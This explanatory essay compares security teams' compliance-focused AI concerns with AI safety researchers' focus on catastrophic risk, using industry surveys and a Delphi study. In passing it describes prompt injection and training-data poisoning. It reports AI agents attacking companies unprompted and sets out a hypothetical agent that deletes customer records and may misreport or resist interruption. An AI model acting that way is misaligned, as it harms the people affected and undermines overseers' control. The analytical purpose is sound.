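# Why cybersecurity teams focus on compliance and reputation rather than catastrophic AI risk

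## What do security teams and AI safety researchers each mean by AI risk?

Cybersecurity protects computer systems, and the information in them, from theft, tampering and disruption. AI safety, a younger and much smaller field, studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. People in both fields talk about "AI risk" and "AI security", but they often mean different things. A security team at a bank or hospital tends to mean harm that AI could cause its own organization, such as when an employee pastes patient files into a chatbot, a regulator imposes a fine, or a fraudster clones the finance director's voice. AI safety researchers tend to mean harm that could affect everyone.

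AI safety researchers' gravest concern is catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or comparably large harm to society, including human extinction. One route is misuse, as when a terrorist group uses a capable model to help make a pathogen. Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Here researchers usually worry about a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and is capable enough to keep pursuing them when people object. Researchers also worry about concentrated power. A government, a company or a small group could use AI for work that once needed soldiers, officials and employees, who could limit its power by refusing to cooperate. Ordinary security work is relevant to all these risks because anyone who steals a powerful model can try to remove its safeguards.

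People who move between the two fields sometimes complain that cybersecurity professionals focus on compliance and their employers' reputations, and largely ignore catastrophic AI risk. Compliance here means meeting the requirements of laws, standards, contracts and auditors, and being able to prove it. These critics usually attribute this focus to employers paying for compliance and reputation work but not for work on catastrophic risk. They often also call the focus a mistake, but they could be wrong about that even if their description is accurate.

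### Who looks after AI in an organisation

A security team decides who may use which systems, fixes known software flaws, watches for intruders and cleans up after them. It also gathers the evidence auditors and large customers demand. Much of this work rests on the assumption that outsiders will eventually probe or manipulate any system exposed to users or outside data. McNamara, who searches US Army networks for hidden attackers, describes this assumption among threat hunters in *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently*.

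The executive in charge of security is usually the chief information security officer (CISO). In a survey of 662 CISOs between April and November 2025, 64% reported into IT leadership and 36% to business leaders such as the chief executive, general counsel or chief risk officer (Hildreth, 2026, *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*). So most CISOs answer to the part of the organisation that builds and buys technology, including AI. Slightly more than half (52%) said their responsibilities were no longer fully manageable. The reporting lines are straightforward facts, but the firms behind the survey advise and recruit CISOs, so they have some interest in presenting the role as overstretched and growing.

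The CISO shares responsibility for AI with other departments. Lawyers review contracts with AI suppliers and work out which laws apply. Privacy staff protect personal data and people's rights over it. A risk department, where there is one, keeps the risk register, a list of the organisation's risks with an owner for each. IT departments buy and run the tools. The resulting rules, roles and checks are called AI governance, which needs someone to lead it.

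Security teams seldom have primary responsibility for AI governance, judging by the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, produced with Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. In its spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people, privacy departments had primary responsibility in 22% of cases, legal and compliance departments in another 22%, IT in 17% and security in 5%. Yet 53% of respondents said their security function had taken on, or would take on, additional AI governance duties, nearly as many as said so of privacy (57%) or legal (55%). The 5% may be low, because an association of privacy professionals will tend to hear from organisations where privacy staff matter.

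Which department leads AI governance can be a historical accident. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department noticed in 2018 that machine learning might raise legal problems, and brought in IT. That department is still responsible for AI governance. IAPP also found organisations adding questions about AI to the privacy assessments they already used. This is sensible and takes little extra work, but a form designed for privacy will turn up concerns about personal data first, and it has no obvious place to record that an AI system might resist being switched off. The pattern seems to be persisting, as 68% of privacy professionals have now taken on AI governance work, according to IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*.

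Newer evidence suggests that security teams have a larger role in AI governance. *Cybersecurity Study 2026* (2026), by the technology consultancy ISG, found that security teams most often shared ownership of AI governance with data, IT or engineering teams. Some instead gave advice without the power to decide, and others wrote and enforced the rules for using AI. Technical work lagged behind, as 58% of organisations had only partially accounted for AI in their network and security controls and another 27% had not explicitly accounted for it at all.

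ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, has published the longest run of figures on security staff and AI policy. ISACA (2024) found that only 35% of cybersecurity professionals or their teams helped develop AI policy, and that 45% had no part in developing, onboarding or implementing AI systems. ISACA (2025) found that 47% worldwide were involved in AI governance and 40% in implementation. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the most recent figures in September, which are 60% and 54%.

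| ISACA survey | Helped set AI policy, worldwide | Helped implement AI, worldwide | Helped set AI policy, Europe | Helped implement AI, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 35% | 29% | 36% | 27% |
| 2025 | 47% | 40% | 51% | 46% |
| 2026 | – | – | 60% (probably) | 54% (probably) |

The 2026 numbers are in the European columns because they seem to describe European respondents. Mascellino explicitly attributes only some of the results to Europeans, but others match Europe better than the world. For example, 72% in that article found their job more stressful than five years ago, while Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* (2026), a report on the same survey for Australian computing professionals, gives a worldwide figure of 68%. The 60% is therefore probably best compared with the 51% of European respondents in ISACA (2025), which would make the rise nine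 points rather than thirteen. The sample size also fell, from more than 3,800 people worldwide in 2025 to 1,800 in 2026.

Even with that correction, security staff are clearly becoming more involved in their employers' AI policies. In 2024, their lack of involvement could have explained their silence about catastrophic risk, but in Europe, at least, most of them now contribute. However, "contributed to AI policies" might mean drafting the whole document or correcting a paragraph about passwords, and the figures don't show whether anyone raised a harm that would fall outside the organisation.

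### Three meanings of "AI security"

Some of the apparent disagreement between the fields is only a matter of vocabulary. "AI security" can mean the use of AI in attack or defence. Criminals use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, and defenders use it to sort through alerts. Mascellino reports that 37% of organisations automate threat detection and response with AI. AI is a tool for both sides here, and defenders are still protecting the organisation's systems and data.

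The phrase can also refer to the risk that attackers will compromise AI systems. Defenders then have to protect the model, its training data and its connections to other software. McNamara lists the main dangers, following guidance from the US standards agency NIST. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's outputs to work out information about its training data. Poisoning is especially difficult for a security team because, as McNamara points out, the damage happens before deployment. The model may misbehave from its first day, so the team has no earlier period of normal operation to compare it with.

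AI safety researchers more often use "AI risk" to mean the risk that an AI system itself will harm people, possibly with no attacker involved. They test whether models deceive their users and whether monitoring would catch the deception. They also study how to limit a model's access so that it could do little damage even if its aims were bad. Security professionals would recognise most of the safeguards, such as narrow permissions, good logs and a reliable way to stop the system. The nearest equivalent in ordinary security is the insider threat, a trusted employee who turns against the employer, though unlike an employee, a widely used model can run in thousands of companies at once.

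These meanings overlap in practice. Information Age reported in September 2026 that AI agents, systems that use tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks, had attacked companies unprompted, and it named agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. To the targeted company's security team, such an attack looks at first much like any other intrusion. An AI safety researcher would want to know why the agent attacked without being asked.

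The term "AI security" is ambiguous in surveys of the profession. A CISO who names it as the year's top priority may be planning to buy an AI product that reads alerts, and may not have considered what an AI system could do by itself.

### An agent deletes customer records

Suppose a retailer gives an AI agent an account on its customer database and asks it to merge duplicate entries. Overnight, the agent deletes several thousand records of real customers, and somebody notices in the morning.

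The privacy staff want to know whose data it was and whether the company can get it back. Under the EU's data protection law, accidental destruction of personal data counts as a breach even if nobody stole it, and the company may have 72 hours to tell the regulator. The lawyers check whether the contract makes the agent's supplier liable and what the company has promised its customers. The risk department asks how likely a repeat is, how much it would cost and who will be responsible for the problem. The communications staff want to know whether the story will reach the press.

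The security team, by contrast, first asks whether a person caused the incident. A customer may have typed hidden instructions into an address field that the agent then read, or somebody may have stolen the agent's credentials. The team also asks why a tool for merging duplicates had permission to delete, and looks for logs and a clean backup. If the agent is still running, the team needs to stop it, which many organisations are poorly prepared to do. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and related jobs. It found that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 12% had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

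Mascellino reports that 71% of organisations had never run an exercise for an AI-related incident. The examples given for such an exercise are sensitive data exposed through AI systems, AI-assisted phishing and fraud, and misuse of generative AI by employees or insiders. The list is not meant to be complete, but it does not include an agent that destroys records without anyone intending harm.

An AI safety researcher would be much more interested in the agent than in the records. Did it misread the instruction, or did it delete the records despite having enough information to tell that nobody wanted them gone? Did its report on the night's work mention the deletions? Would it have behaved differently if it had believed someone was watching? Would it have stopped if an employee had tried to interrupt it? And what would a more capable system with the same tendencies do if it had access to something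 that no backup can restore?

The two investigations diverge once the security team establishes that there was no attacker. This is good news for the retailer. The team restores the backup, removes the agent's permission to delete, writes up the incident and moves on to the next one, and it is hard to fault its work. The researcher finds the case worth studying because there was no attacker, which leaves the system's own behaviour as the most likely cause. The same model may be making the same error at other companies, each of which sees one small accident and has no particular reason to tell the others.

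The case also suggests that "compliance and reputation" only loosely describes what security staff do, since the questions about regulators, contracts and newspapers came mostly from other departments. McNamara makes a similar distinction with the example of a healthcare organisation that introduces an AI tool for sorting patients or writing notes. Governance discussions there cover privacy disclosures, suppliers, human oversight and legal duties, while security teams ask how an attacker might degrade the tool's outputs over time, whether anyone would notice, and what happens when busy staff come to depend on its recommendations. McNamara, who has also spent 20 years as a nurse practitioner, has seen clinicians accept such recommendations so readily that the recommendation became the decision, and doubts that a human's mere presence provides useful oversight. This is a worry about control,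 though a local and undramatic one. It is also the opinion of a single author with an unusual career, and should not be taken as the view of the whole profession.

### Which cybersecurity professionals?

Another difficulty, which McNamara's employer illustrates, is that the term "cybersecurity professionals" covers far more than the staff of banks, shops and hospitals. Some work for governments defending whole countries, so preventing harm to society is part of their job. Academics who study how to fool or corrupt AI models need not care about any company's reputation. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, employ security staff to stop spies and criminals from stealing those models. Such a theft would be a commercial disaster for the developer and might also be the first step towards catastrophic misuse, so the developer and the public have largely the same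 interest in preventing it.

The complaint that security teams focus on compliance and reputation rather than catastrophic risk may be false for the people who guard frontier models. It is most plausible for security teams at deployers, the organisations that use AI systems built by others. General surveys mostly describe these teams, and so few people guard frontier models that their views would hardly change an average taken across every industry.

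## What do security leaders say worries them about AI?

General surveys of security leaders only partly support the complaint that security teams focus on compliance and reputation. When asked about AI, respondents mostly name leaks of confidential data, criminals with better tools, and attacks on their own organisations' AI systems. They often mention compliance but seldom put it first, and they mention reputation mainly as something other failures would damage. The surveys are close to useless for judging concern about catastrophic risk, since respondents seem to have had little chance to mention it.

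### Leaks, ransomware and better-equipped attackers

The *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Accenture, contains the most useful survey because it includes the questions and possible answers beside the results. The survey ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025 and had 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries, including 316 CISOs and 105 chief executives.

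Respondents chose the cybersecurity issue related to generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) that concerned them most. Data leaks came first with 34%, followed by attackers' growing abilities with 29%, including more convincing phishing, new malware and deepfakes. Another 13% chose the technical security of the AI systems themselves, and 12% chose the growing complexity of security governance. Software supply chains and legal concerns about intellectual property and liability made up the remaining 11%.

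A year earlier the order was reversed, with 47% choosing attackers' abilities and only 22% data leaks. The 18-point fall in the share choosing attackers' abilities is too big to be sampling noise, but the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) drew on only 321 respondents, and a different mix of people could explain part of the change. In November 2025, after the newer survey had closed, the AI company Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers used AI at every stage from reconnaissance to theft. If the survey had been run in December, more respondents might have chosen attackers' abilities.

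When asked about cyber risks in general, CISOs ranked ransomware first, as they had the year before. In these attacks, criminals lock an organisation's systems or data and demand payment. CISOs ranked supply chain disruption second and the exploitation of software flaws third. Chief executives put fraud and phishing first and AI vulnerabilities second. It is a little surprising that AI vulnerabilities weren't in the CISOs' top three, since CISOs are the ones who have to deal with them.

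AI is more prominent in newer surveys. The security company Proofpoint (2026) had the polling firm Censuswide question 1,600 CISOs in May 2026, 100 in each of 16 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 78% considered generative AI a security risk, up from 60% in 2025. Most of the detailed findings concern employees: 77% of CISOs worried about losing customer data through public AI tools, 76% thought staff were likely to use AI in ways that could expose sensitive data, and 78% blocked or restricted such use. Ransomware has slipped in this series, and CISOs now cite the takeover of cloud accounts more than any other threat, according to Proofpoint's *The risk has moved* (2026).

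PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries between May and July. Half of the security leaders named attacks on AI systems as one of their biggest gaps in preparedness, followed by threats to cloud services (40%), breaches at outside suppliers (34%) and ransomware (33%). This list ranks threats by lack of preparedness rather than fear, which could explain why it differs from the Forum's. A CISO may dread ransomware but have spent ten years preparing for it.

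The trend in PwC's figures is harder to interpret. In PwC's *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, the previous edition, the four threats that leaders felt least prepared for were cloud threats (33%), attacks on connected products, breaches at third parties, and quantum computing (26%). Attacks on AI systems were outside the top four, then reached 50% a year later. Security leaders may have become alarmed that quickly, but PwC may also have added or reworded the option, which would explain much of the jump.

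### Do compliance and reputation come first?

The figures that best support the critics come from Darktrace, which sells AI-based threat detection. In October and November 2025 it had a research firm survey 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries, 29% of them CISOs, chief information officers or other security executives. According to Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), respondents' top concerns about AI in the workplace were exposure of sensitive data (61%) and violations of regulatory compliance (56%). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, republished Darktrace's account on its website in April 2026, so readers could easily mistake the figures for the Alliance's own.

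In a second post on the same survey, Darktrace describes the 56% as concern about "potential data security and policy violations", and adds misuse or abuse of AI tools at 51%. An employee can violate a company's chatbot policy without necessarily breaking the law, so the two descriptions of the 56% don't show how many respondents had the law in mind. Darktrace also links the top two concerns to fines and reputational harm, but that is the company's explanation, not an answer respondents picked.

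Compliance also ranked high in one other survey. ISACA (2025) asked 632 European professionals in August and September of that year what would keep them up at night in 2026. AI-driven threats and deepfakes came first at 51%, followed by regulatory complexity and compliance at 38%. Supply chain weaknesses (37%) and failure to detect a breach (35%) were so close behind compliance that the order of these three means little. ISACA also represents auditors, so the compliance figure for security teams alone could be lower. That figure also covers concern about all regulation, not just rules about AI.

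Where the World Economic Forum let respondents name up to three obstacles to resilience against cyberattacks, 24% chose regulatory compliance and governance. Five other obstacles were more popular:

- fast-changing threats and technologies (61%)
- suppliers and other third parties (46%)
- shortage of skills (45%)
- old systems (31%)
- lack of funds (30%)

Most security leaders don't seem to resent regulation either. In the same survey, 74% thought cyber regulations were effective. The most common reason was that regulations help raise the board's awareness of security (58%), and 36% said they help secure a budget. Some of these leaders probably use compliance to get money for work they already wanted to do, in which case their focus on compliance is a poor guide to what they care about.

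Evidence that security leaders worry about reputation is harder to find. Reputation appears in Proofpoint's list of boards' top concerns, along with enterprise value, downtime, operational disruption and loss of sensitive data, but that list comes from CISOs describing their boards. Proofpoint also reports that among organisations that had lost a material amount of data, 40% suffered regulatory sanctions and 37% reputational damage. These figures don't show how much CISOs worried about either outcome beforehand.

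The claim is difficult to test because the categories overlap. The Forum's answer list described data leaks as the exposure of personal data, which privacy law protects. A CISO who chose that answer could have been thinking about customers, regulators, press coverage or all three. It would help to know whether CISOs would mind a leak less if nobody could find out about it, but that is awkward to ask in a survey.

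If every worry about leaks counts as a worry about compliance and reputation, the critics are largely right about AI. Ransomware is harder to fit into that account, because an attack can leave a hospital or a factory unable to work. CISOs in the Forum's survey ranked it first two years running. Some other worries are more personal. CyberEdge's *2026 Cyberthreat Defense Report* (2026), a survey of 1,200 security professionals, found that 80% worry AI could affect their jobs, and in Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), 78% of 650 CISOs were concerned about their own liability for security incidents.

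So the claim that security teams focus on compliance and reputation is exaggerated. Security leaders commonly worry about compliance, but other concerns rank higher. The surveys don't measure well how much reputation matters to them in its own right.

### What the answer lists leave out

No survey reports catastrophic risk as a top concern, but this is weak evidence for the second half of the claim, that security professionals ignore it, because respondents can only choose from the answers they are given. None of the World Economic Forum's six answers about generative AI mentions loss of control or harm to society. Its list of seven cyber risks covers AI vulnerabilities, fraud, supply chains, software flaws, ransomware, insider threats and denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic until it fails). That list also omits loss of control. It leaves out compliance and reputation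 as well, so it can't show whether respondents worry more about those than about ransomware.

The wording of the questions also narrowed the answers. The Forum asked which cyber risks concerned people most "for your organization". A CISO who privately believed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone could still honestly answer "ransomware". The generative AI question was about cybersecurity issues, and its percentages add up to about 100, so each respondent apparently gave one answer. Even if the Forum had offered loss of control as an option, the results would have missed everyone who ranked it second.

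Darktrace, Proofpoint and PwC publicise the most popular survey answers rather than the full list of options. If one of them had offered an option on societal harm and few people had chosen it, the headline results would look the same.

Some evidence suggests that security leaders will consider harms far bigger than a fine when a survey lists them. The Forum asked what organisations take into account in their strategies for reducing cyber risk, and allowed several answers. Geopolitically motivated attacks, such as espionage or the disruption of critical national infrastructure, were chosen by 64%, disinformation by 49%, natural disasters by 41%, dependence on undersea cables by 18%, and dependence on satellites and other space-based assets by 15%. In another question, 31% had low confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyber incident. These answers don't show much altruism,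 because a power cut hurts a retailer as well as the country.

Survey questions about AI agents come closest to the subject of control. PwC found that only 22% would authorise agents to take defensive actions without human approval, while 38% would permit partial autonomy and 36% preferred humans to lead. More than half (55%) put the technology's reliability and maturity among their top three reasons for holding back, and 46% named accountability and explainability. In Darktrace's survey, just 14% let AI fix problems in their security operations without a person involved, and 92% were concerned about the security implications of using agents across the workforce. The 92% presumably includes people who were only mildly concerned. On a separate question, about outside models such as ChatGPT, Darktrace reported that 44% were strongly concerned.

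These respondents have good practical reasons to be wary. An agent with access to a company's defences could cut off a hospital ward's computers by mistake, much as the retailer's agent deleted the wrong customers. An AI safety researcher would approve of their caution, but someone can think today's agents are too unreliable to be given more authority without having any opinion about whether later systems might resist correction.

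But the lists may reflect what security professionals talk about. The World Economic Forum held a workshop with its cybersecurity council a month before the survey opened, spoke to 52 people in focus groups, and met 21 security executives in October. If loss of control had come up repeatedly, it would probably have been in the report. The Forum also gathered 35 members of its expert councils to discuss threats up to 2030. One of the councils that contributed to the resulting chapter focuses on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The chapter covers robots and autonomous systems, digital currencies, satellites and undersea cables, climate and natural disasters, and quantum computing. The closest it comes to loss of control is a passage about intelligent robots becoming less predictable.

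This is better evidence of indifference than the absence of an answer that respondents weren't offered. It is still weak, because the Forum meant the chapter to cover technologies other than AI, and the discussions were about cybersecurity from the start. Fieldwork for all four main surveys had also ended by July 2026, before the September reports that AI agents had attacked companies unprompted.

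### Who pays for the surveys

Much of this research is marketing. CyberEdge lists thirteen sponsors at the front of its report, most of them companies that sell security products. One sponsor, Google Cloud, offers the report on a page that also invites readers to sign up for product updates and special offers. Even if the numbers are accurate, sponsors can influence a survey, mainly by choosing what to ask and which results to put in the headline.

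The table lists what each organisation sells alongside the top answer in its survey. The questions differed, so the five surveys don't measure the same thing.

| Survey | What the organisation sells | What respondents were judging | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, with Accenture | Accenture sells consulting, including on security | Cyber risks to their organisation (CISOs only) | Ransomware |
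| Darktrace | AI that learns what is normal in an organisation and flags departures from it | Concerns about AI at work | Exposure of sensitive data |
| Proofpoint | Protection for email, cloud services, data and AI agents | Cyber threats | Takeover of cloud accounts |
| PwC | Consulting and managed security services | Threats they are least prepared for | Attacks on AI systems |
| ISACA | Training and professional certificates | What will keep them up at night | AI-driven threats and deepfakes |

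The advice published with the findings tends to favour the sponsor's products. Darktrace tells readers to monitor prompts in real time, manage the identities of AI agents and hunt for shadow AI, meaning tools that employees use without approval. It also argues that past attacks are a poor guide to how AI systems will behave, and that defenders need to learn what "normal" looks like in each organisation, which is what Darktrace's technology is designed to do. PwC concludes that managed services have become essential. ISACA is a non-profit that doesn't sell security software, but it recommends training and certificates in AI security, both of which it offers. The advice may be sound, but each organisation would have given it whatever the findings were.

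A sponsor can also make a steady situation look worse. Proofpoint announced that data loss had become less common but more damaging, because 40% of affected organisations suffered regulatory sanctions in 2026, up from 34% in 2025. But the share of organisations with any material data loss fell from 66% to 53%. Multiplying the two shares shows that about 21% of all surveyed organisations lost data and suffered sanctions, compared with about 22% the year before. The share with reputational damage stayed at about 20%. Perhaps fewer organisations had small losses, which left a higher proportion of serious cases in the affected group.

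Organisations without a product to sell can exaggerate too. A World Economic Forum survey asked whether each of seven cyber risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same, and 87% of respondents said that AI vulnerabilities had increased. The Forum reported that 87% had identified AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk, but that figure could include people who thought fraud was growing faster. Computer Weekly's *Business leaders see AI risks and fraud outpacing ransomware, says WEF* described the result correctly.

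Sponsorship probably inflates the level of worry in these surveys and shifts it towards problems that somebody can buy help with. Leaks, AI-assisted attacks and compromised AI systems turn up in surveys from organisations that sell quite different things, so these concerns are probably real even if the percentages are too high. Sponsorship may also help explain why the surveys leave out catastrophic risk, since a company has little reason to pay for a question about human extinction when it sells nothing to prevent it.

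### A poll about an AI takeover

Delinea (2023), which sells software for controlling access to sensitive accounts, asked about the threat of AI in a survey whose published results mostly concern passwords. It polled 100 people in the business hall of Black Hat USA, a large security conference in Las Vegas, in August 2023. On AI, 34% said that it was still early days and that current systems were "not truly AI", 22% said that an AI takeover was already here, and 11% were confident that AI would never take over.

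Security Magazine's *22% of BlackHat USA attendants believe AI takeover is already here* put the most startling of these figures, which represents 22 people, in its headline. Delinea surveyed people passing through an exhibition hall, who are not a random sample of conference attendees. Even with a random sample of the same size, the true figure could easily have been anywhere from 14% to 30%. Only 36% of respondents described themselves as members of a security team, and another 21% were CISOs, chief information officers or chief technology officers.

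The bigger problem is that "AI takeover" could mean many things. The 22 people at the trade fair who said it had already happened were surrounded by stands advertising AI, and may have meant only that every product now included some. It is hard to believe they thought machines had seized control of the world. The 11% is no easier to interpret. The other 89% did not necessarily think a takeover was possible, because they include the 34% who said the technology wasn't really AI yet, as well as people who may have had no view.

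The poll is also more than three years old, and the systems that those respondents dismissed as not truly AI were far weaker than the agents companies use now. A better survey would name a specific outcome, such as loss of control, and ask security staff how likely they think it is within a given period. It would separately ask whether preventing that outcome is part of their job. Someone who thinks loss of control is quite likely but not their job to prevent is in a very different position from someone who thinks it is science fiction, yet both would tick "data leaks" on the Forum's list.

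## How do the priorities of AI safety researchers compare?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts on AI risk how likely AI was to cause harm on various scales and, separately, who was responsible for preventing it. The experts gave some kinds of catastrophe roughly a one in five chance of happening by 2030. They held AI developers and governments mainly responsible, rather than the banks and hospitals where most security teams work.

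AI safety researchers were only part of this panel, so its answers are an imperfect guide to their views. Surveys of forecasters and of AI researchers in general help fill the gap, and together they suggest that the two fields disagree much more about how severe the harm could be than about which threats are worth watching.

### A study in three rounds

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Repeated rounds should clear up disagreements that come from misreading a question, and anonymity stops the most eminent panellists from swaying the rest.

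The study covered 24 categories of risk, drawn from a database of 1,725 risks compiled from earlier frameworks. Some of them, such as loss of privacy, attacks on AI systems, and fraud and scams, would be familiar to any CISO. Others covered discrimination, unemployment, environmental damage, a race between AI developers, and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones.

For each risk, panellists spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" future with no additional precautions against AI risks, and once for a future in which organisations and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm, a much lower threshold than human extinction, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as the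 global collapse of democracy.

It is still far above anything most security teams plan for. Suppose a bank exposes the records of 900,000 customers and loses $50 million as a result. The CISO might well lose their job, but on this scale the breach is only "substantial", the middle of the five levels.

### What the panel feared most

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, and the probability that each would cause a catastrophe within five years.

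| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that are good at things like deception, hacking, designing weapons or copying themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems. The severity scores are so close that the order of the five means very little.

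Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with precautions, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality and unemployment, and none fell below 5%. Adding these figures up would not show that some catastrophe is nearly certain, because the same event could count under several categories. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for an overall probability.

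Misaligned AI, the classic concern of AI safety researchers, is not in the table. The panel gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and 9% with precautions. It was also outside the top five when all the panellists, whatever their expertise, chose up to three risks that most concerned them. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of panellists), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (both 21.6%). Dangerous capabilities overlaps with misaligned AI, so some panellists who feared misaligned AI may have chosen it instead. Even so, the top five risks are varied, and much of the list concerns what people will do with AI.

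Neither privacy nor fraud made the panel's top five on either measure, although data leaks were security leaders' most common concern about generative AI in the World Economic Forum's survey. This is probably the clearest difference in priorities between the two groups. It shows only that the panel expected other things to be worse, not that they thought leaks were harmless.

The best-known international review of AI safety is similarly broad. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published its latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Saeri and colleagues describe the series as a catalogue of threats from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control. A catalogue doesn't rank threats by priority, but the range of this one might surprise people who think AI safety is only about runaway machines.

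### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel thought the people most vulnerable to AI risks were AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as employees and members of the public who are subject to AI decisions. It rated both groups highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly through lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage. It considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. Health care also scored highly for loss of privacy, discrimination and unsafe reliance on AI.

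The panel rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for almost every risk, and gave similar ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated the public as minimally to moderately responsible. One panellist argued that the public has too little power to reduce the risks, and that blaming them could make the harm worse.

Deployers came in between, with moderate to high responsibility for many of the risks. Saeri and colleagues argue that deployers would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. A hospital can refuse to buy a dangerous model, but it can't stop the developer from selling it to others. If this is right, a security team that leaves loss of control to others is doing roughly what AI risk experts would expect, though it would still be partly responsible for how its own organisation uses AI.

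The ratings are hard to interpret because panellists gave a single score to cover whether an organisation ought to act, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how far it contributes to the harm. A deployer might get a middling score because it has a strong duty to act but little ability, or the reverse, and a security team would need quite different advice in each case.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis. So at least one large deployer of AI was willing to pay for research on catastrophic risk.

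### Are the panel's estimates too high?

Panel members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. Slightly under half of the panel said they had expertise in AI that pursues its own goals, and 38% in attacks on AI systems. Some members are therefore presumably security specialists, which makes it awkward to compare the panel with the security profession as if they were separate groups.

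People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers and to accept an invitation to rate them. Respondents also rated severity only in their own areas of expertise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both facts could push the estimates up.

Another panel gave much lower odds. In May and June 2026, AI experts forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median forecast was 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 1% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. By 2100, the figures rise to 2% and 10%.

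Much of the difference comes from the definitions, since a tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, while the Delphi study's threshold was only one million deaths. But the institute also asked about a far smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Its experts gave this at most a 25% chance by 2031, counting every possible cause. The Delphi panel gave about 21% to each of two categories, even though its death threshold was much higher and its financial threshold was the same.

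The Delphi panel may have been counting harm that adds up over many events. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would come to more than $100 billion. A panellist who added up losses in this way could expect a "catastrophe" without imagining anything unprecedented. Panellists could also reach the top level by counting intangible harms. The Delphi figures are therefore better as a guide to which risks worry these experts than as forecasts, and they are weak evidence about the chance of mass death.

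### What do other AI researchers think?

Most AI researchers don't work on safety, and their worries are closer to those of a CISO. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in June and July 2024. From a list of negative effects of AI, they most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Members of the British public had chosen the same three in an earlier survey.

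The researchers also described in their own words what worried them most about AI. About 11% wrote about malicious use and 9% about misinformation. Only 3% wrote about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and another 4% wrote about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology.

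This seems to contradict the most recent large survey on extreme outcomes with published results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and was published in full two years later. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. Depending on question wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more. Seventy percent thought society should give AI safety research higher priority.

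Both results could be accurate. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The difference matters for interpreting the surveys of security leaders, which usually report the most common worries. If a survey of that kind can make AI researchers look almost indifferent to extinction, it could do the same to CISOs.

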